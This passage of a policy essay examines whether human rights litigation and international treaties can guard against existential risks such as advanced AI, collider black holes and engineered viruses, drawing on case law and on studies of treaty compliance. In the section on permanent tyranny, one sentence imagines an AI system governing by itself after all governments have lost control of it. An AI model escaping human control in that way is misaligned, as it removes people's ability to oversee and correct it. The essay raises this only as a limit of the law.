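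This reasoning is hard to defend. The villagers wanted a court to examine whether the station was dangerous, and they lost because they had not already proved that it was. Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the eight dissenters, wondered whether local people had to be "irradiated before being entitled to exercise a remedy". He also quoted the villagers' point that the authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people in their zone, which suggests that officials had thought about accidents there. According to InforMEA, the Court later applied the same test in *Athanassoglou*, a case about another Swiss nuclear plant.

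### The end of the world in court

The Large Hadron Collider led to the closest thing so far to a human rights case about extinction. Its opponents feared that it would create small black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. In August 2008 a group that included the German biochemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights for an urgent order to stop the launch, which went ahead as planned on 10 September. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the Court refused the order but still had to consider whether the experiment violated the right to life. According to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, the Court gave no reasons for the refusal.

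Other suits ended on jurisdictional grounds. In 2010 an American appeal court pointed out that the United States was only an observer at CERN, so its failure to write an environmental impact statement could not cause the destruction of the Earth. In January of that year, MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* reported that no suit had yet failed because of the science.

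A few weeks later, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), ruled on a complaint from a German woman in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for a limit on collision energy until experiments had disproved the danger. The court refused to hear the case. According to a press report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world (2010)*, the court said she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

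The judges' reasoning is much more useful than the result to someone worried about extinction. They did not object that the complainant shared her risk with the whole planet. They also excused her from completing the main proceedings in the lower courts, because the collider would reach the disputed energy before those proceedings ended and, if she was right, no later judgment could help her. E.H.P. had asked for a similar exemption and been refused.

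The court applied a sliding scale to the right to life. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. Harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded, judged by the current state of science and technology. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way for such harm to happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions, and must hold back if it is taking part in the activity itself. Citizens have to live with purely speculative risks, since otherwise large physics experiments would be impossible.

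The Zurich complaint did not meet that standard. The few scientists who supported it claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most physicists thought the models had already been refuted. A complaint about advanced AI would start from a stronger position, because the warnings are not confined to a few experts. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers who work on existential risk, cites a survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5%.

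Such a case would still be difficult. The order comes from a panel of three judges and applies the German constitution, so it binds no other country. The judges also said that courts should not replace a government's responsible assessment of disputed science with their own. A claimant would have the best chance against a government that had helped develop AI, or promoted it, without assessing the risk.

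### Rising seas and hot summers

Claims about climate change have gone further, partly because the harm has begun. After New Zealand deported Ioane Teitiota to the Pacific state of Kiribati in 2015, he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that rising seas were making his home island uninhabitable. In *Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2019), the Committee accepted that his fear was more than hypothetical and that he could claim to be a victim. He lost because the threat was not imminent enough. Kiribati might become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, but the Committee thought this left time for the government, with foreign help, to protect or move its people.

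Two remarks in the decision are relevant to extinction. The Committee repeated its rule that a risk must be personal and cannot come merely from general conditions in a country, "except in the most extreme cases". It also said that life in a country at risk of disappearing under the sea may become incompatible with dignity before the country is submerged. A danger that everyone shares can therefore count if it is severe enough. However, in allowing ten to fifteen years, the Committee assumed that people would see the harm approaching and adapt, which is reasonable for rising seas but probably wrong for an engineered virus.

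In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), eight people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained on behalf of themselves and six of their children. Floods had damaged their crops and family graves. The Committee again found no breach of the right to life, for much the same reason as in *Teitiota*, though some members disagreed. But it held that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture by failing to protect the islands in time.

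Australia had argued that nobody could attribute climate change to one country. According to *Views Adopted by the Committee Under Art. 5(4) of the Optional Protocol*, a commentary on the case, the Committee avoided this objection by taking climate change as given and looking at what Australia itself should have done, for example to adapt. This approach works for harms that a state can adapt to, such as by building a sea wall. Since no state can adapt to extinction, a claimant would have to challenge the failure to prevent it.

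The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women brought the case with four individual members. Older women are more likely than most people to die in heatwaves. The Law Society of Ireland's *ECtHR throws out two climate-change cases* reports that the four individuals did not qualify as victims, but that the association was entitled to complain and won under the right to private and family life.

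The Court required individuals to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. It asked whether an association was lawfully established, dedicated to protecting people's rights against climate change, and genuinely representative. The association did not have to prove that any of its members would have passed the individual test. The Court also relaxed the test for causation, requiring only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. A state could not excuse itself by arguing that its own emissions were too small to matter.

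An association could try the same against a government that failed to regulate AI. But the judges tied the exception to the special features of climate change, including a large body of agreed science, and might not extend it to AI. The exception would not help at the UN Human Rights Committee, where only individuals can complain, although a representative may act for them, as E.H.P. did.

The European Court of Human Rights has since been strict about who can bring climate claims. *Fliegenschnee*, summarised in the Court's *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025), concerned a minister's refusal to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Three individuals failed because they had no evidence that climate change had affected them personally. One was a farmer who blamed it for crop failures, according to Maastricht University's *Proving the Obvious*. ECHR Blog (2025) lists eight earlier climate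 cases that the Court also declared inadmissible, and argues that the new decision rules out fossil fuel bans based on rights. A claim for a ban on advanced AI would probably meet the same resistance.

| Case | Danger | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| *E.H.P. v. Canada* | Radioactive waste | Remedies in Canada not yet tried |
| *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* | Nuclear tests | Victim status, with no proof of a real threat |
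| *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* | Old reactor | Imminence |
| Collider, Strasbourg | Black holes | Urgent order refused without reasons |
| Collider, Germany | Black holes | No coherent account of the danger |
| *Teitiota v. New Zealand* | Rising seas | Imminence |
| *Billy v. Australia* | Rising seas | Imminence defeated the right to life; claims about home and culture succeeded |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* | Heatwaves | Victim status defeated the individuals; the association won |

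### One person's risk and everybody's

Suppose a technology creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction every year. Each person's yearly risk of dying from it is then also 1 in 10,000, which is close to the average risk of dying on the road and too small for anyone to persuade a court that it made them a victim. Yet with about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 820,000 a year.

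By comparison, imagine a village of 1,000 people beside a badly run chemical plant that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of exploding and killing them all. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. But each villager's risk is 1%, a hundred times higher than in the extinction case, and a court would take a complaint from any of them seriously. A test based on one person's risk therefore ranks the two dangers in the wrong order. The test depends only on the probability, so the result would be the same whether the technology threatened ten people or ten billion.

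The expected toll also doesn't distinguish separate risks from a shared one. If 8.2 billion people each ran a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year, the number of deaths would be within about 2,000 of 820,000 in 19 years out of 20. Governments could plan for that, and survivors could sue. If everyone shared a single risk of the same size, nobody would die in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and everyone would die in the other. The chance of that happening within a century is about 1%, and until it happens there is no injured person to bring a case.

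Some philosophers would object to adding up risks in this way. Rights are supposed to protect each person from being sacrificed to a larger total, so a court that counted expected deaths might end up justifying abuses. This is a fair objection to using totals to limit someone's rights, but it is much weaker when, as in the example, the total is only a reason for the state to be careful and nobody has to be sacrificed.

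The German sliding scale would handle the example better than the Strasbourg test, and so would the rules some safety regulators use. Under long-standing Dutch guidelines for dangerous plants, an accident killing ten or more people should have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, and one killing a hundred or more should be a hundred times less likely. That formula cannot be extended to the whole of humanity, because the resulting limit would be impossibly small, but a treaty could set a limit on the same principle. The duty to license dangerous activities, on which Druzin and colleagues partly rely, does not depend on one person's share of the risk either, but it is hard to find someone who can enforce that duty before an accident.

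### Rights of people who do not exist yet

Derek Parfit described the "non-identity problem" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a person's parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Any large policy alters where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Suppose a government lets a reckless AI industry grow, the industry causes a catastrophe, and in 2200 the survivors' descendants live poor and dangerous lives. If the government had been strict, those particular people would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard for them to say that the policy made them worse off.

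This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that wronging a person means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it is less serious for human rights. A child born to enslaved parents has a right not to be a slave, even if that child would not have existed without slavery. Herrler (2022) argues similarly in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations* that people hold human rights from birth "regardless of their identity", so someone born into conditions below the minimum has a complaint whoever they turn out to be.

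Herrler then argues that people who cannot yet hold rights can still give rise to duties today. The argument rests on three assumptions: people with human rights will live in the future, what people do now can affect those rights, and the rights most at stake concern basic needs, such as food, water and a safe home, which are unlikely to change. If all three hold, there are present "obligations with advance effect". Every duty to prevent harm exists before the harm occurs. For example, someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer does wrong today, although none of the victims has been born.

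Extinction undermines the first assumption, because the people who would have lived afterwards never become rights-holders. Herrler acknowledges this challenge and replies that existential risks threaten future people's living conditions, not their status as rights-holders. That is a good answer for the article's main example, a runaway release of methane that leaves the planet barely habitable, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills everybody in a week.

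A narrower version of the argument can still hold. If an extinction happened in 2110, nearly all of its victims would be people not yet born today who will certainly exist if nothing goes wrong before then. They will have a right to life, and decisions made now can endanger it. Herrler's reasoning therefore covers the last generation, whenever it lives, but not the generations that would have followed it. This may be enough for a court, since the same precautions would protect both.

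Herrler also argues that date of birth can be a ground of discrimination. The Universal Declaration forbids distinctions based on race, sex, birth "or other status", and although "birth" there means parentage, the list is open. A policy that benefits people alive now and leaves the danger to people born later could be indirect discrimination, even if nobody intended it. This argument fits pollution better than extinction, because discrimination requires a comparison between two groups, and people who never exist are not a group that anyone has treated worse.

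Germany's constitutional court avoided some of these puzzles in 2021, when it partly upheld complaints against the country's climate law. As Herrler recounts, it said that neither unborn people nor whole future generations have individual rights under the constitution, but that the state can have an "objective duty" to protect them. The complainants were already alive, and the court reasoned that weak limits now would force drastic limits later in their own lifetimes, and so already interfered with their freedom. The European Court of Human Rights similarly said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that states owe their Convention duties to people now alive, while recognising the burden that later generations will bear.

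### What binds states

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations are the most ambitious text on the subject. Legal experts adopted them on 3 February 2023, after six years of research and consultation. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* describes their main contribution as treating future generations as holders of human rights, whereas recent UN documents referred only to those generations' "interests". Under the Principles, states must prevent threats to those rights and let representatives of future generations go to court.

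The Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will, so they have the same gap as Herrler's argument. The drafters had good reason to be careful, because a right to be born could be used against abortion and contraception. The Principles state that nothing in them undermines the reproductive choices of women and others who can become pregnant.

The General Assembly adopted the more modest UN Declaration on Future Generations without a vote in September 2024, together with the Pact for the Future. In the Declaration, governments promised to take account of the needs and interests of future generations and to hold a review meeting in 2028, but they did not say that future people have rights. In the Pact, they acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices.

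The Maastricht Principles and the Declaration are both soft law and bind no state. Private experts wrote the Principles, so governments may ignore them, though a judge may find them persuasive. The Declaration has more political weight because governments agreed to it. The two Covenants and the European Convention do bind their parties, but nobody has yet won a case under them on behalf of people not yet born.

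National constitutions are more promising than this suggests. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler report in Verfassungsblog that 81 of the 196 constitutions they examined (41%) mentioned future generations in 2021. Some of these clauses are only in preambles, and many concern natural resources, but judges who want to protect future people can still cite them.

On the same site, Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter propose that when the law allows several acceptable answers, such judges should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. This rule would be simple to apply to a virus experiment with little benefit. It would be harder to apply to a dispute about AI, because each side would claim that its answer was better for humanity's future, one citing the danger and the other the diseases that AI might cure.

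### Whether extinction is more than many deaths

Lawyers can avoid this question for most purposes, because eight billion deaths are reason enough for a duty to prevent extinction, whatever else might make extinction wrong. But the answer affects how much is worth spending on precautions and how the law should treat an extinction in which nobody is killed.

Suppose an engineered virus made everyone sterile and did no other harm. People would live out their lives, and humanity would end in about a century. The right to life would be of little use. The living could make serious complaints about their health, their bodily integrity and their right to found a family, but these wouldn't quite capture the problem that nobody would be left.

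In a 1986 essay on nuclear war, the philosopher Michael Sandel argued that extinction would be "a loss beyond the loss of lives" because it would destroy the common world of peoples and traditions in which individual lives have meaning. He doubted that the language of individual rights could express this loss. Herrler discusses the essay and replies that human rights are also about relationships, and that the Universal Declaration refers to "all members of the human family".

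The law on genocide partly supports Herrler. In 1946 the General Assembly distinguished the killing of individuals from the denial of "the right of existence of entire human groups". The crime protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and extinction would destroy every one of them. But genocide requires intent to destroy the group, which an AI company or a careless virologist would not have. McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide is meant to fill much the same gap.

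A philosopher who believes that nobody can be wronged by never existing would say that a virus that sterilized everyone would wrong only the living, while one who counts the value of lost future lives would consider it among the worst things that could happen. Human rights law does not settle this disagreement. It was written to protect people from governments, and its drafters had no reason to think about human extinction.

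### Who speaks for future people

Bliss spent time with the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation that researches how law can protect the long-term future, and interviewed 53 people for the study. Lawyers for a social movement usually answer to the people they claim to help, who can complain, give instructions or find another lawyer. One interviewee noted that future generations cannot do this because they have no way to communicate with people alive now.

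These lawyers try to make up for this with what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", choosing their goals and strategies through formal procedures designed to have the greatest effect and to reduce their own biases. This may well lead to better decisions, but it does not make the lawyers accountable, because they themselves decide what counts as a good result. They can be fairly confident that future people would not want to inherit a pandemic, but they have far less idea whether those people would accept a small risk from AI in return for the wealth it might bring.

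Treaties have a clear advantage here because states can owe each other a duty not to build a certain system. The ban will protect people born in 2100 whether or not anyone has settled what rights they have. A breach does not require a victim, and the non-identity problem does not arise.

But future people are no better represented at a treaty conference than in court. The governments that negotiate answer to living voters, armies and companies, and if they all agree to relax a limit, no party is left to object on future people's behalf. In theory, a right is harder to bargain away. Herrler favours official representatives to speak for future generations when decisions are made, but admits that their powers, selection and legitimacy would be open to dispute. Such posts can also lose their independence. Hungary created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2007 and merged the post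 into its general ombudsman's office about four years later.

The public might support stronger legal protection. Eric Martínez and Winter report in Verfassungsblog that both legal experts and laypeople think the law should protect the long-term future much more than it does, and that the experts consider this feasible. But such surveys measure approval in principle, because respondents do not have to give anything up. Lawmakers tend to reply that they have more immediate problems, or "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", according to one of Bliss's interviewees.

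### Permanent tyranny

Nearly all these obstacles disappear for one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's and Bliss's definitions of existential risk both include outcomes in which humanity survives but its future is permanently ruined. Suppose a government used AI to watch everyone, predict dissent and replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused its orders, so that nobody could ever remove it. The right to life would again be of little help, because such a government might not need to kill many people, but most of the rest of human rights law was written to restrain governments like this one.

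If a tyrant used AI to hold power, the victims would be alive and easy to identify. A journalist in prison would not have to prove that the harm is imminent, and it would be clear who caused it. People born later under the same government would have the same rights from birth, without having to show that they would have been better off under a different government. A treaty that limited only the computing power used to train AI might completely fail to address this danger, since systems well within the limit could be enough for a tyrant.

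An established tyranny would not obey a human rights court and would probably have left its jurisdiction, so the law has to work earlier. It has a better chance of acting in time against tyranny than against extinction, because each step toward tyranny usually injures someone. A person whose messages the police have read, or whom they have detained without a hearing, can sue over that injury without predicting where it will lead.

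Human rights law fits existential risks less well when no state is responsible. It would be of little use against an AI system that governs by itself after every government has lost control of it. It also would not help much against a stagnation in which people were healthy, free to speak and able to vote, but had permanently lost the ability to achieve anything more. Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe, but a human rights court would struggle to find a violation.

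## Whether human rights treaties and other treaties change what states do

A recognised right or a strict treaty makes people safer only if it changes what governments do. Since the late 1990s researchers have used statistics to test whether treaties have this effect, mostly on torture, trade and the environment, and they still disagree about the results.

### Treaties in general

The broadest test appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Over ten years, the international lawyer Steven Hoffman and a team at York University in Toronto searched 24,096 records for studies that had measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with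 Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier, and the team analysed 53 treaties.

The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, or trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance had measurable intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that even in social matters, a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with two of the largest improvements: less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour.

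The study also compared four design features of treaties. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, made a detectable difference. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency rules did not. This weakens the case for relying on the UN's human rights committees, which have complaints procedures and oversight but no penalties. It equally weakens the case for a framework convention on AI that left enforcement to a later protocol.

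The averages are less damning than they look. To combine a study of torture with a study of pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives the same Z as an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. Z therefore measures how clearly researchers could distinguish an effect from zero, and is only weak evidence of how much good a treaty did. A field with a poor average can also include a great success, such as the Montreal Protocol among environmental treaties. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied many of these treaties too little to detect a benefit.

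The finding on enforcement is a correlation, which may arise because governments accept penalties mainly for promises they already mean to keep. But the team planned this comparison before seeing the data. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by field, enforcement and number of parties.

Treaties negotiated by small groups did better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. That seems encouraging for an AI agreement among the few countries that host the leading developers or make advanced chips. But Poirier suspects small groups succeed partly because their members already think alike, and the United States and China do not.

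Studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. The team infers that the publicity and contacts around negotiations change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, talks on AI could do some good before any state ratified a treaty, but a limit on dangerous research has to hold for decades after the publicity ends.

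Later research suggests that environmental rules can gain some of the strength of trade law when they are included in trade agreements. *Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies* reviews 44 papers from 1992 to mid-2024 and concludes that such provisions generally help the environment, depending on their design. A government could similarly make access to its market for chips or laboratory equipment conditional on safety rules. Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker (2013) found that more countries join environmental treaties that offer assistance, and that dispute settlement procedures also tend to attract members.

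### Early studies of human rights treaties

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But richer, more democratic and more peaceful countries tend to respect rights anyway, so Hathaway adjusted for these and other influences. After that, ratification of the worldwide treaties usually made no significant difference, and where it did, the countries that had ratified did worse than expected. In fully democratic countries, however, ratification was associated with better practices.

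Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty is also a public statement. A government can earn praise for that statement and escape pressure to change, because hardly anyone checks what it does next.

The worse-than-expected results are fragile, though. For the Genocide Convention, the link between ratification and worse practices was statistically significant only when Hathaway allowed for fixed differences between countries, and for the Convention Against Torture only when she did not. She also found that ratifying the European Convention on Human Rights was associated with trials that were less fair, but that analysis had few observations. Hathaway did not claim that treaties cause abuse. Abusive governments might be keener to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about violations in countries that have ratified.

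Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They scored each country from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Countries that had ratified more of six core human rights treaties tended to have worse scores. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme level two years later.

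They also found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights scores. They call the combination a "paradox of empty promises", in which a government ratifies a treaty for show and campaigners then use the promise to put pressure on it.

When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for factors that affected all countries in a given year, the link between ratification and worse human rights scores shrank by half and was no longer significant, but the benefit from non-governmental organisations remained. This is what one would expect if the scoring itself had been changing from year to year.

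### Who ratifies, and who keeps the score

The effect of a treaty is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join, a problem known as selection. A country that never tortures loses nothing by ratifying a ban on torture, so its good behaviour looks like an effect of the treaty in a simple comparison of members and non-members. The opposite error arises when a dictator ratifies to win foreign approval. The treaty then seems to have failed, or even done harm, when the government was already abusive before it joined.

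Researchers try to get round this by finding something that influences whether a state ratifies but doesn't affect rights in any other way. One possible example is how many neighbouring countries have joined the treaty. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) reports that this often pushes a government to ratify. The method fails if neighbours also influence each other's police or courts directly, which is hard to rule out.

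Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reached a more hopeful conclusion than the earlier studies. She found that ratification improves practices on average, especially in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Her explanation is that people demand their treaty rights when they have both a reason to and some chance of success. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of these rights, while citizens of stable autocracies risk prison with little prospect of change. Because a worldwide correlation cannot show that people make these demands, she also traced campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia.

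The two leading countries in AI are China, a stable autocracy, and the United States, a long-established democracy, so neither belongs to the group in which Simmons found the largest effects. Americans already have protection for free speech, but a treaty against extinction would give them a new protection, so they might still have a reason to use it.

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, questions the scores on which the more pessimistic studies rely, arguing that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. For instance, the Guatemalan state had been making opponents disappear since the 1960s, but Amnesty International did not document this until 1976. If a country treated prisoners equally badly in 1980 and 2000 but ratified a treaty in between, stricter monitoring would lower its score and make the treaty look harmful.

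To correct for this, Fariss took as a fixed baseline the records of extreme events such as genocides and mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. He then modeled the standard behind the annual reports as one that could change over time. On the corrected scores, respect for rights had improved, and ratification of the Convention Against Torture was associated with greater respect for rights. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) reported the same positive link for ratification of human rights treaties more generally.

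Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, reran Fariss's model with random numbers in place of the real data on torture and political imprisonment, and got the same upward trend. When they counted every type of violation equally, the trend disappeared. Fariss replied that the critique contained many factual errors and little evidence that monitors' standards had stayed the same. Much of the disagreement is about whether a decline in massacres is a good guide to trends in torture. Monitors almost certainly became stricter, but nobody knows exactly how much.

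Even correct scores could mislead, because when ratifications and rights scores both follow long-term trends, a statistical test may attribute to a treaty a change that would have happened anyway (Chilton and Posner 2018, *Treaties and Human Rights*). The same rise in ratifications can therefore make treaties look harmful on the old scores and helpful on the new ones. Human rights treaties probably do modest good in countries where people can organise to use them, and the evidence of harm seems weak.

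### Whether states obey judgments

When a court rules against a government, it requires something more specific than the general promise the government made by ratifying the treaty. A committee of government representatives supervises compliance with the European Court of Human Rights' judgments, and it still had about 3,900 open at the end of 2024. These included a little under half of the previous decade's "leading" judgments, the ones that reveal a new or general problem. Some open judgments are recent and governments have partly carried out others, so an open case does not always mean that a government has refused to comply.

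The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has a poorer record of finishing cases. By the end of 2024 it was supervising around 300 cases and had closed a few dozen after states fully complied. Its judgments often contain many separate orders, so a state that obeys most of them still counts as non-compliant. In 2010 Fernando Basch and colleagues published a study of 462 measures that the Court and the Inter-American Commission had called for between 2001 and 2006. States had carried out 36% fully, 14% partly and the rest not at all.

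The full title of OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, which refers to a glass one-third full or two-thirds empty, suggests that states comply with about a third of the UN committees' decisions, which are not binding. Some governments will not take part in reviews, and Burundi's delegation once walked out of its own.

States pay compensation and apologize publicly far more readily than they investigate and punish their own officials. Basch and colleagues found that states investigated and punished officials in only about a tenth of the cases they examined. States are also slow to carry out orders to change a law, because a parliament has to agree. Britain took twelve years to make even small changes after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 against its ban on voting by prisoners. Governments resist hardest when they think their hold on power is at stake.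 Turkey kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison after the Court ordered his release in 2019, and continued to hold him after it ruled in 2022 that Turkey had broken its duty to obey.

A government would need new legislation to comply with an order to license AI companies, so compliance might take years. An order to halt a programme that the armed forces considered vital would probably meet the kind of refusal that Turkey gave. States are most willing to pay compensation, but that does not prevent a catastrophe.

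### From average effects to extinction

The average effect of a treaty against torture is a reasonable measure of its success. If ten countries stop torturing prisoners and one carries on, the treaty has done a great deal of good. But with some existential risks, a single country that carries on may be enough to cause the disaster.

Suppose 20 countries could build a weapon and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying a ban. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With five such countries, it is 77%. This is a reason to act while few countries have the technology. Average compliance still matters where each violator adds a small, separate danger, as with accidents in virus laboratories, because every laboratory that improves its safety makes an accident less likely.

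A successful treaty's effect would also be very hard to detect. If a treaty halved the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of surviving 50 years would rise from about 95% to 97.5%, so researchers could learn almost nothing from half a century of survival about whether the treaty worked. They would have to count inspections, leaks and near misses instead, and would then face the problem that Fariss identified. Better inspectors find more near misses, which could make a good treaty look like a failure.

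Enforcement usually comes after a breach. In a trade dispute, the injured country can raise tariffs until the other side gives way, and most of the damage is reversible. After an extinction, no country would be left to retaliate. Penalties in a safety treaty would therefore have to apply to early violations, such as refusing an inspector or hiding a purchase of equipment. Expulsion, one of the penalties Poirier and Hoffman consider, could backfire if it ended inspections of a dangerous state.

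The poor record of human rights treaties may understate what a treaty on existential risk could do, if its parties could see what the others were doing. Hathaway points out that governments have little incentive to police each other's human rights records, because a state that abuses its own citizens does not directly harm other countries. A reckless laboratory or AI developer does endanger other countries, so their governments would have a selfish reason to complain. Hathaway also contrasts human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, which Simmons found had a substantial influence on governments. Information about compliance with that rule is easy to get.

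### Doubts about both routes

Eric Posner, the Chicago law professor who wrote with Chilton on treaty statistics, argued in openDemocracy that there is little evidence that countries improve after ratifying human rights treaties. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* asks what he is comparing the treaties with, since constitutions are vague too and few people conclude that they are useless. This is a good answer to the claim that human rights law is worthless, but it gives no reason to rely on that law for something as urgent as preventing extinction.

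In a 2026 interview with Kipp in *The Difficult Target*, the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi says that states seem unable to agree on new treaties or renew old commitments on trade, the environment and disarmament. He adds that people have seldom invoked international law as widely as they do now, and that even leaders who start wars call them self-defence. People can therefore use legal language to shape arguments about AI before any institution can settle them.

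James Dawes, the delegate who watched the Glasgow climate talks weaken their pledge on coal, is pessimistic about institutions of every kind. His *The future of human rights* responds to an essay by the sociologist Austin Choi-Fitzpatrick, who asks what would happen if today's courts, states, markets and protest movements could not cope with upheavals in technology, climate and world power. Choi-Fitzpatrick treats this as a thought experiment and suggests preparing for a second era of human rights, with new goals, tools and allies. Dawes thinks these institutions are already likely to fail and that Choi-Fitzpatrick is too calm about it. Weeks after Glasgow, four countries blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Dawes expects such crises to make each other worse.

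But both meetings worked by consensus, so they are better evidence against letting a few governments veto an agreement than against law in general. Dawes is also hopeful about one legal reform, making "ecocide" (severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage) a crime at the International Criminal Court. He predicted that a formal proposal alone would immediately help climate efforts, because executives at companies such as BP would fear prosecution. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa made the proposal in September 2024, but five months later BP announced that it would spend more on oil and gas.

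Dawes finds an answer to despair like his own in *Evidence for Hope* (2017), by the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink. As he reads it, human rights institutions grow stronger when people believe in them and weaker when people give up on them. This fits Simmons's account, in which a treaty works because citizens think it worth invoking. Sikkink also argues from the data. She and Ann Marie Clark described an "information paradox", in which campaigners uncover so much abuse that the world appears to be getting worse, and Fariss built on that idea.

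Belief in an institution helps less with technical tasks. Trusting inspectors does not enable them to find a hidden laboratory, and it could make governments careless if the inspectors were missing things.

Dawes compares those who work through existing institutions to people who handed out cloth masks during the Covid-19 pandemic while others dreamed of a vaccine. The masks saved lives, though they could not end the pandemic. The comparison fits efforts to prevent torture, where every prisoner spared is a gain, but it fits efforts to prevent extinction only if weak rules lower the risk enough to give governments time to agree on stronger ones.

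## The record with nuclear, biological and other powerful technologies

Treaties on weapons and human genetics are too few for statistical studies like those on torture and trade, but they are closer to existential risk. For some of these technologies, governments have made separate treaties and human rights bodies have issued statements, so the two approaches can be compared.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

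The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but have no deadline. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras to make sure none goes missing.

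About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the treaty, violated it, announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) explains at most part of this, because the United States also protected or threatened allies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, that had considered building a bomb. But the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that countries that ratified the treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in them are more willing to ratify.

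The inspections improved after a serious failure. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had looked only at the buildings and material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

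Disarmament has depended much more on agreements between Washington and Moscow. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two governments destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its arsenal.

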